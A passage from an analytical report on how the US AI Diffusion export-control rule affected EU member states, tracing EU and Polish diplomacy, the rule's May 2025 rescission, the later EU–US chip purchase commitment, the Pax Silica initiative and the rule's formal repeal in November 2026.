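| French firm equips a data centre in Germany | No, but the firm signs a certificate | None needed |
| Polish firm equips a data centre in Germany | Yes | Unclear: presumption of approval, or the quota policy |
| German firm equips a data centre in Poland | Yes | Probably presumption of approval |
| German owner resells chips to a Polish firm in Poland | Yes | Presumption of approval until Poland's cap ran out |

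The rule would hardly have affected the French firm. Its supplier would have had to send the certificate to BIS only for a buyer receiving a total of 253 million TPP, or about 16,000 H100s.

The rule's treatment of the Polish firm in Germany is the hardest to defend. The firm would have needed permission from Washington because its head office was in Poland, while the French firm next door, under the same German law and export authorities, would not. BIS might well have granted permission, and its quota policy fit the case poorly anyway, because BIS planned to count chips by destination country and Germany had no cap. But the Polish firm would still have had to apply and wait.

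A German firm building in Poland could avoid separate licences by becoming a universal validated end user. It would then have to give BIS 180 days' notice before sending chips to a new data centre and keep within the 7% limit, which would allow a company with 10,000 chips in total to place up to 700 in Poland.

A German distributor's resale would have needed BIS's permission, as would the shipment of chips from Germany to Austria in Euronews' example. Nobody would have stopped the goods at the border, but selling them without permission would have broken American law. The small-order exemption would not have helped the distributor. It also did not cover transfers within a country, so even a sale between two companies in Warsaw would generally have needed a licence.

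The Commission was right that the rule would have divided the market for AI hardware, but it would have divided the market for computing power much less. The certificate restricted rentals only when they were used to train the most advanced models, so a company in Tallinn could have rented thousands of H100s in Finland for any other purpose without a licence.

The harm from the hardware division would have depended mainly on how quickly BIS processed applications. BIS estimated that the rule would add about 800 applications, a small number for a licensing system that covered the whole world. If that was right, most European companies would never have had to apply. But if the estimate was too low, a Polish firm in Frankfurt could have waited months for a decision on an application that a neighbouring French firm did not have to make.

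## The negotiations before 15 May 2025 and what followed

European governments had one week to raise the rule with the Biden administration, which had written it, before Donald Trump took office on 20 January 2025. They then had to start again with officials who had not yet decided what to do about the rule.

### The last week under Biden

Virkkunen made the first approach on behalf of the whole EU by telephoning Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, by 16 January. The call was unlikely to change anything, because Raimondo's department had just issued the rule and she had only days left in the job.

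Member-state officials discussed the rule on 15 January in the Council's working party on dual-use goods, which deals with export controls. According to the Council of the European Union's *Outcome of Proceedings of the Working Party on Dual Use Goods* (2025), many governments were concerned about the "divisive approach" and the criteria behind it. They broadly agreed to take the matter to a higher level, either the directors responsible for export controls or the member states' ambassadors in Brussels. The Commission asked governments for data on how the American measures would help or harm their companies.

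According to the minutes, the Commission partly linked the American rule to the EU's own fragmented export control system. Member states share a list of dual-use goods, but each government enforces the controls itself. At the same meeting, some governments were reluctant to align their policies further because they regard export control as a national matter. If the US has to rely on 27 separate authorities to keep a chip from reaching Russia, it has some reason to judge them separately. This weakens the argument that the US had to treat the EU as a single unit, though it doesn't explain why Portugal and Spain were in different tiers.

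Poland was also talking to the Americans directly. After the unproductive meeting with embassy staff on 14 January, a deputy foreign minister, J. Wiśniewski, met the US ambassador, Mark Brzezinski, on 15 January. Standerski told the Sejm that the Americans promised further technical and political consultations. On 16 January, officials from three Polish ministries met Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, and pointed out how sensitive the decision was while Poland held the EU presidency. The Americans suggested that they might review the decision on Poland, but gave no details.

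This was the most encouraging message any European government is known to have received that week, but it came from an administration with four days left in office and concerned only Poland.

On 22 January, two days after the inauguration, Michał Baranowski, an under-secretary at Poland's development and technology ministry, met David De Falco, who handled Europe and Eurasia at the US Commerce Department. Polish representatives also discussed the rule with several American companies at the World Economic Forum in Davos that week. This was sensible because many of those companies wanted to sell more chips and had better access to the new president than the Polish government did.

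### One European response or several

Poland, which held the Council presidency, was meanwhile trying to organise a common position. On 21 January its foreign ministry argued in a presentation to the Digital Diplomacy Network that the rule sent the wrong signal about transatlantic cooperation and that Europe had to stay united on trade. A week later the Polish government's presidency committee adopted talking points that called for joint negotiations, but these were not a formal decision by the 27 governments.

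The Commission received the national positions on 6 February and said it would raise the issue with the new administration. By 11 February it was trying to put together a single response to BIS, according to *EU prepares comments on US export control rules for AI chips* (Bertuzzi and Pandiello, 2025). It was collecting written comments and had asked governments to keep it informed about any bilateral talks with Washington.

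At the AI Action Summit in Paris that February, Poland's deputy prime minister, Krzysztof Gawkowski, discussed lifting the restrictions on Poland with US vice-president JD Vance. Erling's *Poland hopes Trump will reverse Biden-era AI chip restrictions*, published by Reuters in March, carried Standerski's account of this discussion. Standerski called the dialogue with the new administration "very constructive" and saw a "big chance" that Poland would move to Tier 1. If Poland had moved and nothing else had changed, sixteen member states would have stayed in Tier 2, and the group seeking equal treatment would have lost its most active member.

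Standerski also said that Poland could count on the Commission's support, so Warsaw apparently saw no conflict between the two approaches, and there may have been none while neither had succeeded. It is unclear how far the bilateral talks had got, but on 9 March Standerski wrote that the Polish embassy in Washington was still trying to arrange a meeting with the new administration.

Poland does not seem to have offered much in return. Aleksandra Uznańska-Wiśniewska, a member of the Sejm, asked what the digital ministry had done to obtain the doubled cap, and whether it had prepared any controls to show the Americans as a guarantee. Standerski listed the meetings and said more were planned, but named no such controls. The ministry had a political reason not to ask for the doubled cap, because doing so would have meant accepting a place in Tier 2, which it called unacceptable. But offering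 stricter controls would also have helped the case for Tier 1.

The formal way to object was to send BIS a written comment by 15 May. In early February, Standerski told a Sejm committee that the new US government would review feedback from Poland, other countries and companies until that date, Polskie Radio reported. Poland planned to submit its own position, and the Commission and the member states were preparing theirs.

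It is unclear whether any of the 67 comments in the Bureau of Industry and Security's docket came from the Commission or a European government. European industry did take part, with DIGITALEUROPE writing on 9 May that the new administration had a chance to "abandon the previous administration's approach". On 13 May the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, which left any government still drafting a comment with little reason to finish it.

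### An offer of tighter export controls

In May 2025, the member states agreed a joint political declaration on controlling exports of AI, quantum and semiconductor technologies, which was the EU's best answer to American worries about diversion. The Latvian Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2025) linked the declaration directly to the dispute, explaining that the US wanted to restrict Nvidia processors to prevent their re-export to third countries, and that the member states had worked together to strengthen their own controls and "promote trust between transatlantic partners".

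The declaration was only a political commitment. The next step, which the member states had agreed in the working party, was to add the goods to Annex I of Regulation 2021/821, the EU's common list of dual-use goods. Exporters need an authorisation to send anything on that list out of the EU, so a distributor in Vilnius or Munich has to apply to its national authorities before shipping a listed chip to Central Asia. American law already restricted many such re-exports, but a European listing gives national customs and licensing officers their own legal basis for stopping these shipments.

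This addressed BIS's concern much more directly than Poland's military record or the Commission's remarks about friendship. The member states were already planning it, and the American rule gave them another reason to act. The Latvian ministry traced the effort to control these technologies back to 2022 and said it was also meant to keep them from the Russian military. The working party had been discussing common EU controls since at least December 2024, and its January minutes record that the member states already agreed on the urgency.

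The declaration also came too late to have caused the rule's withdrawal, unless American officials took it into account in advance. Latvia's foreign minister, Baiba Braže, was due to sign it on 22 May, nine days after BIS abandoned the rule. Her ministry was still writing then that the US "intends to introduce" the restrictions.

The Commission updated Annex I in a regulation of 8 September 2025, which took effect that November. The additions included advanced computing chips, quantum computers and equipment for making semiconductors. The update removed differences between national lists, but member states kept control of licensing and enforcement, so how well the lists are enforced still varies by country.

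### Why Washington dropped the rule

On 13 May 2025, two days before the compliance date, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced that it was rescinding the rule. Jeffrey Kessler, the under-secretary in charge of BIS, told its enforcement officials not to apply it. In its announcement, *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025), BIS argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with "dozens of countries by downgrading them to second-tier status".

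The third reason was close to the European complaint, although BIS did not mention the EU. *Transatlantic cooperation on AI and national security* (Calcara and Meyers, 2026) notes that BIS did not emphasise the rule's effect on transatlantic relations. The observation is fair, since "dozens of countries" also covers India, Israel, Switzerland and the Gulf states. In an earlier statement, BIS had also put the American economy first. It called the rule "overly complex, overly bureaucratic" and promised a much simpler replacement, according to Jenner & Block's *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*.

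The change of administration probably mattered most. Kessler expressed reservations about the rule at a Senate confirmation hearing in February, before most of the lobbying. But the outcome was not yet settled. A Commerce Department official said in March that it was still too early to know what the administration would do, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Chip Industry Group Urges BIS to Revisit 'Burdensome' AI Diffusion Rule*. Trump's officials could have kept the caps and changed the list of countries, or just postponed the compliance date.

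Judging by the reasons BIS gave, American companies had a strong influence on the decision to rescind the rule. Two of the three reasons, innovation and regulatory burden, were the chip industry's main complaints. Google, Microsoft and OpenAI had all criticised the rule, as had Republican senators. The Semiconductor Industry Association filed its comment a month early so that the administration would have time to act on it. The association argued that the caps would push buyers towards foreign suppliers, even those with worse technology, and questioned whether BIS had the resources to run the system after a 10.5% budget cut. Anthropic, however, asked BIS to keep the rule and strengthen it.

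European pressure is difficult to separate from company lobbying because American firms that wanted to sell chips in Europe made much the same case as the governments that wanted to buy them. Microsoft and others told Trump's team that the restrictions should not extend to a group of American allies. The chip association complained that BIS had "inexplicably" left more than 20 NATO members (the correct number is 19) out of Tier 1, including Poland and Czechia.

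The announcement also came in the week Trump was travelling to the Middle East, while the heads of several American companies were looking to expand their AI investments abroad. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) notes that the press had predicted the withdrawal in connection with the trip. Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates were also in Tier 2.

Maroš Šefčovič, the EU's trade commissioner, said at a press conference on 21 August that the rule was "one of the first issues" he had raised in trade talks with the Americans, and that he was "very glad that they took it on board", according to Export Compliance Daily's *US-EU Trade Framework Includes Export Control, Chip Purchase Commitments*. There is no reason to doubt that he raised it, but he was defending a trade deal in which the EU had accepted a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the US,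 so he had a strong reason to point to something the EU had won.

BIS dropped the limits for about 120 countries. If Europe had been Washington's main concern, adding seventeen countries to the Tier 1 list would have been simpler. European objections probably made the decision easier to defend as good diplomacy, but BIS would quite likely have withdrawn the rule without them.

### The price of access: $40 billion and security rules

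The EU and the US published a joint statement on trade on the same day as Šefčovič's press conference. The EU said it intended to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips for its computing centres. It also planned to adopt security requirements "in line with those of the United States" to stop technology from leaking to "destinations of concern". The US would "endeavor to facilitate such exports once such requirements are in place".

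At about €30,000 a chip, the price the Estonian professor Tanel Tammet had used in January, $40 billion would buy a little over a million chips. The combined caps of all seventeen Tier 2 members would have allowed about 850,000 H100s over three years. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because newer chips cost more and would have used up more of the cap, and France, Germany and the other Tier 1 members would be buying too. Still, both governments were now discussing quantities that would have been hard to reconcile with the old limits.

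The statement treated the EU as one buyer, as the Commission had wanted. It also committed Europe to guarding the chips, which was much of what BIS had wanted from the Diffusion rule. Šefčovič said that American officials wanted to be sure that once the chips were in Europe, "they will stay in Europe". He added that many of the companies buying them were ready to accept such safeguards. Bermingham (2025) concluded in *EU to curb AI chip flows to China* that the US had given up limiting which member states could buy the chips but still expected to control where they ended up.

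That was better for Poland and Portugal than the rule had been, but slightly worse for Germany and France, which had faced almost no country-level conditions under it. The phrase "endeavor to facilitate" does not oblige the United States to approve any sale, and American policy kept changing. Calcara and Meyers point out that Trump later said only American firms would get Nvidia's most advanced Blackwell chips, a policy that would have excluded all 27 member states.

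### Pax Silica

In December 2025 the US launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for AI, semiconductors and critical minerals and to reduce dependence on China. It again raised the problem of whether member states would act jointly or separately. The US had divided them in January 2025 by putting them on different lists, and they could now become divided again by joining Pax Silica at different times.

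Sweden and Greece had joined the project by April 2026, but the EU as a whole had not. The Netherlands, which Washington particularly wanted because the chip-equipment maker ASML is based there, hesitated to join an American-led project that bypassed the EU. Calcara and Meyers thought it unclear whether Washington had left the EU out on purpose to deal directly with national governments.

The Commission wanted governments to join together rather than one by one, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica*. On 27 March 2026, the member states' representatives failed to authorise the Commission to negotiate. Agence Europe's *Semiconductors* reported that the plan had broad support and that only France would have voted against it. France's representation in Brussels disputed that it was alone, saying that seven other countries were also asking for clarification and objecting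 to how Washington was handling the negotiations, according to Agence Europe's *Pax Silica and semi-conductors* (2026).

France's deeper objection was about sovereignty. French officials described Pax Silica as an attempt to colonise Europe, at a time when the EU was promoting technological independence. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands disagreed and argued that the EU needed a united front towards Washington, Euronews reported. All four countries had been in Tier 1. The Diffusion rule had been easy for the Commission to oppose, because no government could openly defend discrimination against its neighbours, but it was much harder to agree on a common policy on how closely to work with the US.

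To get its authorisation, the Commission consulted the State Department and then confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force and would not interfere with the EU's own decisions. It also gave the member states guarantees about their role in the initiative, because France and others wanted to know how far the Council would be in charge, according to Agence Europe's *EU Member States set to authorise Commission*. The ambassadors approved the plan without discussion on 3 June.

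On 25 June the European Commission announced in *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) that it had signed the declaration on behalf of the EU. Germany and the Netherlands also joined, according to Evertiq's *EU ansluter sig till Pax Silica för AI och halvledare* (2026), which cites the Financial Times and lists Greece among the new members too. So the EU signed collectively, but the United States also kept separate arrangements with individual member states.

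### The formal repeal in November 2026

The Diffusion rule remained in the regulations for eighteen months after the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) stopped applying it. Companies could ignore the caps, but they couldn't be sure which other parts of the rule still applied. BIS removed the rule on 19 November 2026 through another interim final rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026).

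BIS abolished the worldwide licence requirement and the controls on AI model weights. It kept the test that brings foreign-made chips under US jurisdiction wherever they are shipped, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). An Nvidia chip made in Taiwan and shipped to Warsaw is therefore still subject to US export law, even though the seller no longer needs a licence just because the buyer is in Poland.

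The new rule has its own, much shorter country list, which includes no EU members. BIS now requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it sees a higher-than-normal risk of diversion there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements.

European data centres do face a new restriction, which is the same in every member state. A seller needs a licence to supply chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if it knows that the centre will provide significant computing power to companies headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country. BIS set the threshold at 12,000,000 TPP:

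12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 760 H100s

An operator in Frankfurt or Warsaw that rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese developer would be over the limit. Operators that were already providing this much computing power to such customers have 90 days to get a licence. BIS exempted the recommendation systems that online shops and social media companies use.

The commerce secretary can add countries to the list of five after consulting either the secretary of state or the president's national security adviser. BIS also said it would watch for governments that tolerate evasion and might respond with import restrictions, new licence requirements or a lower status in the US export control system. The EU's membership of Pax Silica may offer little protection, because BIS listed Singapore, which was already a member according to Agence Europe's *Member States approve EU participation in US ‘Pax silica’ initiative*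 (2026).
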